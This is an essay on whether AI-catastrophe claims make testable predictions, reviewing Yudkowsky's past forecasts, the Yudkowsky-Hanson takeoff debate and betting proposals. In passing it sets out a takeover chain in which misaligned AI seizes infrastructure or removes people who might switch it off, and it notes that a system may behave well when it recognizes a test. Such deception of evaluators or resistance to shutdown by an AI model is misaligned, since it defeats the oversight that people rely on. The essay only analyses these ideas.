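# Demands for Testable Predictions and Bets in the Debate over AI Catastrophe

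## The predictive standard and the claims of AI catastrophe

Some researchers and writers defend the catastrophe claim, which is that advanced artificial intelligence will, or probably will, kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Much of the early argument for this claim came from the rationalist community, a loose network of people who try to reason better, centered on the online forum LessWrong. The forum grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the catastrophe claim and a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

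The same community teaches that people who believe something should be able to say what they expect to observe because of it, and should be willing to bet on it. Since about 2010, skeptics have applied this rule to the catastrophe claim. Some dismiss the claim outright, while others give it a low but serious probability. They complain that it yields no testable predictions, that its predictions have failed, or that the people who profess it do not bet money on it.

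### Beliefs that pay rent

Yudkowsky published the standard statement of the rule, *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, on 29 July 2007. He begins with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person says yes, because the air vibrates, and another says no, because no brain hears anything. Yudkowsky asks what each would expect to find on walking into the forest, or on playing back a recorder left beside the tree. Both would expect the same things, so they disagree only about the word "sound".

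A belief can pass this test even if it doesn't describe an experience. In another of the essay's examples, someone drops a bowling ball from a building about 120 meters tall, next to a clock with a ticking second hand. Nobody can see or hear that the Earth's gravity is 9.8 meters per second per second, but we can use that figure and the building's height to calculate that the fall should take √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about five seconds. If the second hand points to 12 at the drop, it should point to 1 at the crash. A crash after twenty seconds would mean something in the calculation was badly wrong.

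Yudkowsky's contrasting example is phlogiston, a substance that early chemists invoked to explain fire. He says they always fitted phlogiston to a fire after seeing it burn, and never got a prediction from it about what a fire would do. He thinks it is even more useful to ask what a belief forbids than what it predicts. A belief that forbids nothing "floats", meaning that it is connected to other beliefs but not to any observation. He argues that beliefs should "pay rent" by leading us to expect particular experiences, and that we should discard those that don't.

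The essay allows beliefs about things no one has observed, as long as they have observable consequences. It therefore does not rule out a claim about AI far beyond human level merely because the claim concerns the future. Yudkowsky also does not say how soon the consequences must be observable. A belief whose only distinctive consequence is thirty years away meets his rule but is little help to someone who has to decide something this year, and much of the later argument about AI is about this problem.

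A plan for a LessWrong meetup, titled *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* after the essay, ranks the essay's lesson among the most used in Yudkowsky's collected writings. The plan turns the lesson into an exercise in which participants name beliefs they hold, then say specifically which experiences those beliefs lead them to anticipate.

### Bets, probabilities and scores

A bet applies the same discipline to two people at once. If one person gives an event a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, both should want to make an even one-dollar bet, since each expects to gain 60 cents on average. But they first have to agree on what counts as the event, by what date it must happen, and who decides whether it did. Vague disagreements often disappear when people try to settle these terms.

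People also ask for bets in debates unrelated to catastrophe. In a 2010 exchange on LessWrong, Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, wrote that he would bet his life against a dollar that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Another commenter, who put the probability at about 97%, asked whether he would make an actual bet. Christiano offered to pay a million dollars if someone found a method for solving 3SAT, a standard logic problem, with a running time that provably grew no faster than the fourth power of the problem's size. In return, if a proof that P does not equal NP won general acceptance, the commenter would pay $10,000 with a probability of one in a million, an expected cost of one cent. The commenter wanted smaller stakes and a looser limit on the running time, eventually the seventh power.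 Christiano meanwhile conceded that he had been overconfident, since the chance that he and most computer scientists were completely wrong was small, but probably not as small as one in a million. He also remarked that the bet suited him because he would probably stop caring about the million dollars in a world with such a method. Bets on the end of the world have the same problem to a much greater degree, because the outcome affects how much the money matters.

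Three measures turn stated probabilities into something that others can check.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true. If an observation has a 60% chance when a claim is true and a 30% chance when it is false, the ratio is 2, and someone who began at odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) should move to 2 to 4 (33%). A comment under *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects this ratio to Yudkowsky's theme: credence should follow how much more likely the anticipated observations are if the belief is true than if it is false. But the ratio determines only how far credence should shift, and the final credence also depends on the starting one. A floating belief has a ratio of 1 for every possible observation, so no observation can change its probability.

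Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of 100 statements an 80% chance of being true, about 80 of them turn out true. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little, for instance by forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every day.

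A scoring rule grades individual forecasts and rewards knowledge as well as calibration. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the outcome 80% scores −0.32, and one who gave it 40% scores −1.32. The gap is exactly one bit, so the first forecaster's weight relative to the second should double. The rule also penalizes exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an outcome is 80% likely can expect an average score of −0.72 by reporting 80%, and −0.79 by reporting 90%.

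### The chain behind the claim

The catastrophe claim requires several things to be true, and some could be checked much sooner than others. In a review of the assumptions behind AI existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil describe the core worry as power-seeking intelligence that seizes control of critical infrastructure, or even of humanity. For that to happen, someone must build sufficiently advanced AI. The AI must be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It must be able to prevail over the people and institutions that would try to stop it. And its success must lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, rather than recoverable damage.

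| Link in the chain | What people could observe early | What stays open until late |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build advanced AI | Test results, economic use, AI's share of AI research | Whether progress continues all the way to systems far beyond human level |
| The AI is misaligned | Unintended goals in present systems, and how well training removes them | Whether those findings carry over to much more capable systems |
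| The AI can win | Separate abilities, such as hacking or persuasion | The outcome of a real contest |
| Humanity dies or loses control | Almost nothing | The event itself |

A person's probability for the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its links, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. With illustrative figures of 90%, 50%, 40% and 90%, the product is about 16%. If evidence from existing systems lowered the second figure to 10%, the total would fall to about 3%. Current evidence can therefore change the probability of the claim even though its last link can't yet be tested. How much it can do so depends mostly on misalignment, where test results can be hard to interpret. A misaligned system that recognizes it is being tested might behave well during the test. Someone who expects this and someone who expects the system to be truly well behaved will predict the same result,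 so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The last link also differs from the others because nobody will be left to confirm the prediction if everyone dies, whereas people who survive a loss of control will be able to see that the pessimists were right.

Skeptics sometimes include more in the chain than the usual argument requires. The essayist Freddie deBoer lists four steps in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*: a sudden development must make self-improvement possible, lead to superintelligence, give the system intentions, and inspire it to want to destroy humanity. He is right that each step needs its own support. But an AI with some unrelated goal could remove people because they stood in its way or might switch it off, without wanting to destroy them as such. Self-improvement mainly affects the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.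 A gradual takeoff would allow more time for observation and correction but would not by itself make the outcome safe.

### How the demand for predictions spread

The first sustained demands came from LessWrong's own readers. In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, asked *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He wrote that he could follow many of the individual arguments but could not judge the whole they formed, which he compared to a castle in the air. "Where is the data on which you base those estimations?" he asked. He pointed out that the claims had not been peer reviewed or critically examined by a third party. He also asked why people who knew the subject, such as the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were not giving the same warnings.

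The post drew more than 500 comments. Yudkowsky replied that donors should discount the expected value of each cause by the probability that its claims were true and give to the one with the highest result. Kruel asked for the calculation: "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?" Another commenter objected that only a lunatic would run an experiment on destroying the world, so the evidence had to come from careful reasoning grounded in known physics. That is a fair reply to a demand for experiments, but it does not answer the request for numbers that others could inspect. Kruel said in the same discussion that he donated to the institute. He followed up on 1 November 2010 with a post on what he would like the institute to publish, and by August 2012 he was keeping an index of his critiques.

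Kruel asked what the claim was based on. A dispute on the forum later in 2010 raised the question of what would count against it. A poster who described himself as a researcher in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, argued that each doubling of resources tends to produce the same gain in capability. He cited chess programs, Go programs, chip design and rocketry, and concluded that AI would not "foom", the community's word for an extremely sudden takeoff. He defined foom as growth in which, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, the next six months, and any number of doublings would fit into less than four years. He said he would be proved wrong by a case in which a system's output fed back into its own improvement and produced sustained growth faster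 than exponential.

The poster offered a test of his own view and asked Yudkowsky and the other believers in AI catastrophe for a test of theirs. A commenter answered that he should build an AI of about human level and see whether the world as we know it ended within a year. The commenter also thought it absurd to call a prediction unfalsifiable. The poster was furious and wrote that he had asked for an event short of the apocalypse but had been given the same prediction again.

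Both men had a point. The claim rules out some outcomes and so can be tested, but nobody would want to run the proposed test, and its result would arrive too late to guide anyone. Other commenters made the same demand of the poster, and one asked how the world would look different if he were right. His theory was easier to check than his opponents', since people could watch for faster-than-exponential growth in ordinary technology. But the same critic noted that "the same increase" for each doubling was ambiguous. It might mean the same percentage or the same absolute amount, which give very different curves, and the poster had to specify that he meant a straight line on a log-log graph.

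The challenge reached a far larger audience on 6 June 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He was responding to people who were "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman (2023) put it in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The only answer he reported was that nobody can prove catastrophe won't happen. He called the position non-scientific and questioned the motives of those who held it.

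Andreessen's most useful question is the one about the danger zone, because an answer would identify warning signs that a government or a company could act on. The reply he attributed to his opponents is indeed a poor one, since it could defend any fear. His discussion of their motives adds little, and he had a stake of his own. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. That stake is a reason to put his questions to him too, not to dismiss them. He had forecast that AI could be "a way to make everything we care about better", which is also a claim about the future that one might want to test.

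DeBoer argues that no one has set clear criteria for a runaway AI, so no one can ever declare a prediction about it wrong: "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable." This is a good objection to loose talk of a "singularity", but it is weaker against people who supply a definition, as the LessWrong poster did in 2010 with his shrinking doubling times.

More recent critics rely on the record of actual AI systems. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by the start-up Mechanize, objects to theories that make testable predictions only about future superintelligence. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the term "ultraintelligence" has largely disappeared from serious research and been replaced by terms that are easier to measure, such as "frontier AI". The paper takes this as a sign of growing consensus that observed trends are a better guide than speculation. This is weak evidence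 about catastrophe, because engineers would prefer terms they can measure whether or not the systems they are building will one day be dangerous.

### Three different charges

Critics make three complaints about the claim of AI catastrophe: it predicts nothing, its predictions have failed, and the people who believe it will not bet on it. They often make these complaints in the same paragraph, although each needs different evidence and has a different answer.

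Critics say both that the thesis of AI catastrophe predicts nothing and that its predictions have failed. These charges conflict if they concern the same proposition, because a claim that allows every possible observation cannot have been wrong about any of them. Gyges comes close to this conflict in the closing paragraph of *Against Doom & Pause AI*, where he writes that the thesis of inevitable doom has no specific criteria for falsification, and also that several events should have falsified or at least modified it. As examples, he says that strong AI probably cannot arise in a random basement with anything like current technology, and that human values have proved relatively easy to convey to a language model. An angry poster made both complaints in a single comment in 2010. He mocked believers for expecting the Singularity, the supposed moment of runaway technological change, in 2000,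 then 2005, then 2010, and accused them of holding a theory that no event could refute.

Both writers can avoid the contradiction if their claims are about different propositions. The dates were forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, and they could be wrong without affecting the view of what happens afterwards. Likewise, the basement scenario and the difficulty of conveying values were arguments for doom, separate from the conclusion itself. Gyges rightly says earlier in the same essay that people who believed in doom partly because they expected AI to explode out of a basement should now think doom less likely. The change should be large if that scenario was their main reason, and small if they had other reasons that are just as good. His conclusion that the lack of change shows a position not based on evidence therefore does not follow until someone works out how large the change should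 have been.

The catastrophe claim rules out a future in which AI far beyond human ability is commonplace and people still run their own affairs, so the charge that it predicts nothing is literally false. But two common ways of stating the claim make it very hard to refute. The first gives no date. If the claim is only that AI will destroy humanity eventually, no number of safe years refutes it, whereas a single catastrophe would refute its denial. The second makes the claim conditional, as in "if anyone builds such an AI, everyone dies". A conditional is still a prediction, but this one can't be tested until someone builds the AI. The serious version of the charge is that pessimists and skeptics seem to expect the same observations until the point at which the catastrophe would happen. A pessimist can answer it by naming an earlier observation on which the two sides differ, and stating how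 probable each side makes it.

Critics who say that "the doomers'" predictions have failed need to cite individual past forecasts, with their dates, wording and names, because the group never issued any jointly. They also need to include what each forecaster got right, since calibration can't be judged from misses alone.

Someone who refuses to bet may not really believe the probability they state. They may equally have refused because the terms were bad, the money was too little to bother with, or a payout after human extinction would be worthless to the winner. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided that last problem in his bet with Yudkowsky by paying first. Most other proposals replace extinction with something both parties would live to see, such as an AI milestone or a jump in economic growth. Those bets require an earlier event on which the bettors' expectations differ, which is what critics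 have been asking for since 2010.

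## Checking Eliezer Yudkowsky's past forecasts

In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accused Yudkowsky of failed predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Two months earlier, in an essay usually called "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky had written that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone on Earth. Garfinkel thought many readers, especially newcomers, were becoming frightened largely because Yudkowsky was. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

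Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. People use such estimates to decide, for instance, whether to work on AI or on pandemics, so it still matters whether the right number is 5% or 99%. He acknowledged that the examples in his post were cherry-picked and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better.

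### Two forecasts that came due

The earliest example concerns extinction from nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom. In an essay he finished in 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that this technology would arrive "no later than 2010", but it had not arrived by then. He considered its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and thought it could destroy the planet. His solution was to build superintelligence first, which Garfinkel understands to have been a large part of the reason for founding the SIAI.

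Humanity's survival is weaker evidence against the forecaster than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction. But Yudkowsky was also wrong about when the technology would arrive, an earlier step in the forecast that people could have observed whether he was right or not.

The second example is about AI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky's small team expected its "final stage AI" to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. In the same passage, the team called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding, so the miss counts against him less than a confident one would. He sounded surer about the work meant to produce this AI. The SIAI promoted a new programming language, Flare, promising that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. In 2005 he told potential recruits that his latest theory of AI might let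 the project get by with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel infers from the lack of later research building on this work that it was of little use, but he admits that he had not properly read the main technical papers.

One commenter objected to holding the nanotechnology forecast against Yudkowsky, who wrote it at twenty. The commenter compared it to a bad high-school essay and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organization to prevent it and spend years working on it. The old forecast also closely resembles the current one. This is a fair answer, although one forecast from 1999 can't show much about how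 Yudkowsky reasons two decades later.

Garfinkel's last example is that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these misses into account. Yudkowsky had mentioned them in a 2021 essay, where he quoted his 1999 forecasts of superhuman AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology "before 2015". He admitted the error but said little about what he changed in his method as a result. He added that almost nobody attached probabilities to forecasts in 1999, though the idea of putting numbers on such beliefs was already available, since Robin Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990.

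### Confidence in unfinished arguments

Two more of the examples criticize arguments rather than identify failed forecasts. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of that time had gaps too large to support such a figure, mainly because they were built on the assumption of an extremely sudden takeoff. A critic replied that the classic case works about as well if AI takes four years to far surpass humans as if it takes a week. Garfinkel later narrowed his point to the claim that people in the early or mid-2000s had no good grounds for great confidence in a fast takeoff, because its advocates had not yet addressed the arguments for a slow one.

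The other complaint concerns "coherence arguments". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, called its utility. Some writers inferred that a very capable AI, having shed the inconsistencies that others could exploit, would pursue a goal single-mindedly. Critics such as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah object that nearly any behavior maximizes some utility function, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect dangerous behavior. Garfinkel cited Yudkowsky's reliance on coherence arguments as an example of overconfidence. After reading the comments, he conceded that Yudkowsky could be read more favorably and said he might drop the example.

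No event has settled either dispute. A reader who finds the arguments sound will count the same two items in Yudkowsky's favor, so those items can't help that reader decide how much to trust him.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

The remaining example is the richest because two people made opposing claims about the same future. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They debated live in 2011 and wrote further essays up to 2013. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the debate's standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

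Yudkowsky expected a jump in AI ability within weeks or hours, after which the AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the AI then makes the remaining improvements. Hanson also expected very fast growth once machines could think, but he thought AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would grow together by trading with one another, and no single project would leave the others behind.

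Garfinkel found Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for such an extreme forecast. One of them was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, which suggests that a short program can specify a mind. Garfinkel accepts that it might, but a short program may still need enormous computing power before it can do anything clever. He is less careful with Yudkowsky's numbers. His main text says Yudkowsky suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the passage quoted in his footnote, Yudkowsky says the figure "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end, after the AI has nanotechnology. Before that, Yudkowsky allows for some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement. This is still a startling forecast, but other people would have those years in which to notice.

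Yudkowsky thinks he was closer to right than Hanson in their debate, judging by what has happened since. In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn tested that opinion in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, using the roughly 700-page record of the debate. Relying on a single document left less room to pick embarrassing quotations. For each point on which strong evidence had since arrived, 1a3orn asked whether Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's would have been more surprised by what happened.

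| Point in dispute | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict of 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand | Almost no chance of leading to AI | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| AI or computer emulations of scanned brains first | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, for little credit, as both were very unsure of dates |
| AIs exchanging what they have learned | Very hard | Easier as designs converge | Hanson |
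| Improvements spreading between projects | They mostly stay where they arise | They spread | Hanson |
| Algorithms or computing power | Mostly algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |
| The accumulated knowledge of humanity | The right design can skip much of it | Essential | Unclear |
| Insights needed for human-level AI | About ten, perhaps only one or two | A great many small ones | Hanson on this reading, but the wording is open to others |

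1a3orn scores Hanson a little ahead of Yudkowsky, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a large Hanson win, and admits to having skimmed parts of the debate. Much depends on how heavily one weights Cyc against computing power. Hanson was seriously wrong about Cyc. He expected AIs to be able to use its hand-written entries well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing.

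Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power was at least as serious. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or even from 1996. No one has shown this to be impossible, and he has since blamed the heavy use of hardware on researchers' limitations. But his estimate was a misleading guide to what people would build. The computing power that developers used to train AI doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and developers are still racing to get more hardware in 2026. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by noting that a trained language model can run on a laptop. However, the models that did so in 2023 were far weaker than the best ones, and training even those took much larger machines.

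Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson in their debate that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". He took GPT-3, a language model with a fairly simple design and a wide range of uses, as a sign that he had been right. 1a3orn searched the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Yudkowsky did say there that only a few more insights were needed to reach human-level AI. 1a3orn points out that this is a different claim, since a few principles are enough to steer a rocket even though rockets are complicated.

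Paul Christiano divided the credit between Hanson and Yudkowsky differently, in a comment on Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He thought Hanson's view of how soon AI would arrive looked unusually bad. Hanson had asked specialists how far their fields had moved toward human level in twenty years, and extrapolated from their answers. Melanie Mitchell, who works on analogical reasoning, had answered 5%, which at a constant pace implies 400 years for the whole distance. Christiano gave a language model ten of the letter-string puzzles from her research, and it solved nine. He also credited Yudkowsky for expecting general methods to beat systems engineered separately for each domain. But the debate was about whether a small group could take over the world with AI, and he thought it looked even less plausible in 2022 than in 2008 that nine people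 could do so.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He estimated that OpenAI had about 30 staff when it released the language model GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he expected teams of ten to keep advancing the field. Ten months later another commenter counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected many groups of under a dozen people to stay within about a year of the frontier. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of which are large companies.

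In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes revisited the basement scenario that was common "a decade or two ago". Unlike many of his colleagues, he does not expect language models to lead to superintelligence. Someone who shares that view can defend the scenario by saying that the relevant AI does not exist yet. This defense is consistent, but it means that fifteen years of evidence about how people build AI can hardly count against the scenario.

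### An item that either man can win

Hanson wins the point in the table about AIs exchanging what they have learned. Yudkowsky had doubted that even two AIs with the same design could do this easily. He wrote that each would form its own concepts on first seeing an apple, and their later thoughts would in effect be in different languages. 1a3orn replied that the field had largely settled on one kind of neural network, the transformer. Engineers could adapt a language model to handle images, or combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers.

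Some commenters on the comparison sided with Yudkowsky on the same point. One was surprised by how much developers discard by training most new systems from scratch. Another said that two language models could learn from each other's output but had no real way to exchange their internal contents. A third commenter listed research in which averaging did work for language models. This averaging generally required models with a shared starting point, which a critic thought ruled out most pairs of large models.

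These people mostly agreed about what engineers could do in 2023 but disagreed about what Hanson and Yudkowsky had predicted in 2008. Neither man had attached a probability to a precise statement. Suppose, with invented figures, that Hanson had given 80% and Yudkowsky 40% to the statement "AIs will, with little effort, gain from what other AIs have learned, by some route". It came true, so Hanson would earn one bit of credit. Suppose also that Hanson had given 60% and Yudkowsky 20% to "separately trained AIs will routinely merge their internal knowledge". That had not happened by 2023, so Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given the actual outcome 80% and Hanson 40%.

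By late 2026 the first statement looks stronger than it did in 2023. Developers routinely train models on the output of other models. 1a3orn wrote in 2023 that AIs were not independent enough to exchange anything by themselves, but agents now work in large teams and pass instructions and results to one another as text. Directly merging separately trained models, however, has not become the normal way to build a leading system. The evidence since 2023 therefore strengthens Hanson's case on the broad reading, while the narrow reading still favors Yudkowsky.

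The point about human knowledge is just as hard to settle. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go without studying human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for such narrow tools. Language models then learned from a large part of everything people have written, which favored Hanson, and one commenter added in 2023 that the models mostly produced no new knowledge. That addition is out of date, since AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in 2026. Those systems had also learned from human writing, so both men can claim some support.

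### What counts as a track record

Jotto999 had raised this problem in a May 2022 post, a month before Garfinkel's, using the example of a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be on the way, says that nobody can predict when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. To deserve a forecaster's prestige, Jotto999 wrote, the pundit would have to publish forecasts in advance, word them so that people agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and selection. Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky met none of these conditions but talked as though he had a forecasting record.

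Two remarks by Yudkowsky about Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' probability forecasts, prompted the scrutiny of his own forecasts. In April 2022, the site's estimate of when a weak form of AGI would arrive moved about five years closer. Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better reasoner meant watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered what the forecast would look like in three more years. The estimate dropped again in May, after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could both play games and handle language. Yudkowsky said that he had not needed to update. He had not posted a probability distribution of his own. He had said elsewhere that naming years harmed clear thinking and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, though he acknowledged that his behavior implied a median well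 before 2050.

Yudkowsky replied that his April remark implicitly predicted another drop in the Metaculus estimate within three years, and claimed the drop in May as a success. Eli Tyre answered that if the estimate hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten the remark. Another commenter said that most Metaculus users would also have predicted a five-year drop at some point within three years, because the estimate moved so much. Later estimates support this. The estimate was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and March 2038 some time later. Someone who had hinted in July that the estimate would soon rise could have claimed a success just as easily.

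Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI progress, made a better objection. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had never said he had a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" in response. Kokotajlo thinks his own AGI forecasts are better than the typical ones on Metaculus, but he also says that he has little record to prove it and that outsiders may reasonably trust Metaculus instead. A person can honestly hold both views. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at Yudkowsky's institute, likewise objected that disagreeing with Metaculus on one hard question does not commit anyone to claiming they can beat it in general.

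Yudkowsky has a small, more formal record of bets and investments. A registry of bets among LessWrong users listed two losses for him and no wins. But in one of them he staked 1 against 20, which is a good bet for anyone who gives the event more than about a 5% chance, and people should expect to lose most bets like that. He also bought stocks on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, and had agreed with Christiano on a bet about AI at the mathematics olympiad. These are far too few forecasts to measure his calibration.

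Jotto999's standard also applies to Yudkowsky's critics. Bensinger complained that Jotto999 had welcomed Garfinkel's list of misses although it was no more quantitative than the successes Yudkowsky claimed. Jotto999 agreed that the list was not a forecasting record, but thought it fair to point out Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes when someone suggests he has anticipated events well. That is fair as long as readers don't treat the list as a measure of his overall accuracy. The reviewer David Manheim thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, since few people in the community have a significant forecasting record.

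### Pioneers and forecasters

The strongest praise for Yudkowsky in these exchanges is that he took AGI seriously decades before most people did. His admirers can defend even his early dates. In 1999 he predicted superhuman AI for 2020, and if it arrives in the 2020s, he will have been much closer than the many people who would have said "never" or "not for a century".

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has debated Yudkowsky at length, pressed this point in reply to Garfinkel. He wrote that people without embarrassing forecasts mostly avoided them by never making big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously. He argued that listing a person's worst predictions rewards people who say little in public and penalizes those who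 think of something new.

Garfinkel answered that Ngo had conflated two questions. Yudkowsky may be an unusually innovative thinker, but that does not settle whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. Similarly, the first person to take seriously the idea that covid leaked from a laboratory is not automatically the best judge of whether it did. In his later reflections, Garfinkel says he would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, because they have thought about their subject for longest. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, and may have reached it first by being more confident than the evidence justified. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's influence should not affect how much we trust his estimates. He would have us trust them exactly as much if Yudkowsky had never published and a freak magnetic storm had put his ideas into people's heads instead.

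The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle how much less weight to give Yudkowsky's views. Garfinkel concedes that he never weighed Yudkowsky's long experience against his failed forecasts, and that this left his main conclusion without enough support.

Another commenter thought that the choice of whom to believe could change the value of a project by a factor of thousands. Preventing extinction by a pandemic, for example, matters in only one possible future out of 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of them if AI is less than 50% likely to do so. Ngo answered with an example in which an organization's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely to be right and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. A cautious reader could halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then give the result 30% of the weight and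 Ngo's figure 70%, for a probability of about 20% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%). The organization would then be only twice as valuable as it is under Ngo's own estimate.

Both calculations are right, but they apply to different readers. Of Garfinkel's two figures, 5% and 99%, someone who adopts the higher one outright will value pandemic work 95 times less than someone who adopts the lower one, because the chance of surviving AI falls from 95% to 1%. Someone who gives the higher figure 30% of the weight ends up with a p(doom) of about 33% and values the same work only about 1.4 times less. Garfinkel wrote for newcomers, who are the most likely to adopt a figure outright, so his warning matters for them even if Ngo is right about everyone else.

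### From the author to the argument

A bad forecasting record is a reason to trust a person's judgment less, but it weakens an argument only to the extent that the argument relies on that judgment. A calculation of how long a bowling ball takes to fall is just as good whoever performs it. The case for AI catastrophe includes some steps, such as how likely training is to leave an AI with unintended goals, where most readers can't derive a number and rely on someone else's judgment. Yudkowsky's past overconfidence is a reason to rely less on his judgment at those steps. It may also mean that he looked less hard for objections than he should have, which readers can make up for by reading his opponents.

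A failed forecast can weaken an argument more directly if both depend on the same premise. The nanotechnology forecast shares little with the argument about misaligned AI beyond its author and general form, but the forecasts about basements and computing power relied on the same picture of AI as the expectation of a sudden takeoff. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thought a sudden takeoff 60% likely, and gave catastrophe a probability of 50% if takeoff is sudden and 20% if it is gradual. Their total probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20%, or 38%. If the evidence since 2008 lowers their probability of a sudden takeoff to 20%, the total falls to 26%, a reduction of about a third. Someone who had expected a gradual takeoff to be safe should lower their estimate by much more.

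Hanson's error about Cyc likewise does not refute his view that AI will grow along with the economy, and his good forecast about computing power does not make him right about how AI will turn out. The seven items that 1a3orn scored concern how people would build AI and how its abilities would grow and spread, not whether the resulting systems would want what their makers intended. Even a clear winner on all seven would therefore have little authority on misalignment.

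## Paul Christiano's challenge to bet on near-term AI progress

Yudkowsky and Hanson gave no probabilities that later readers could score. In 2021 Paul Christiano tried to avoid this problem by getting Yudkowsky to commit to forecasts. Christiano also takes the danger seriously. He thinks AI systems with goals of their own could easily take control of the future from humans whether takeoff is fast or slow, and he worries more about AI than about engineered diseases. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what people will see in the years before that happens.

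Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate, so everyone would notice. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. He wrote a running commentary on the essay on 14 September 2021. Later that month he argued about it on Discord with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who had built an influential model for forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. The three published the transcripts.

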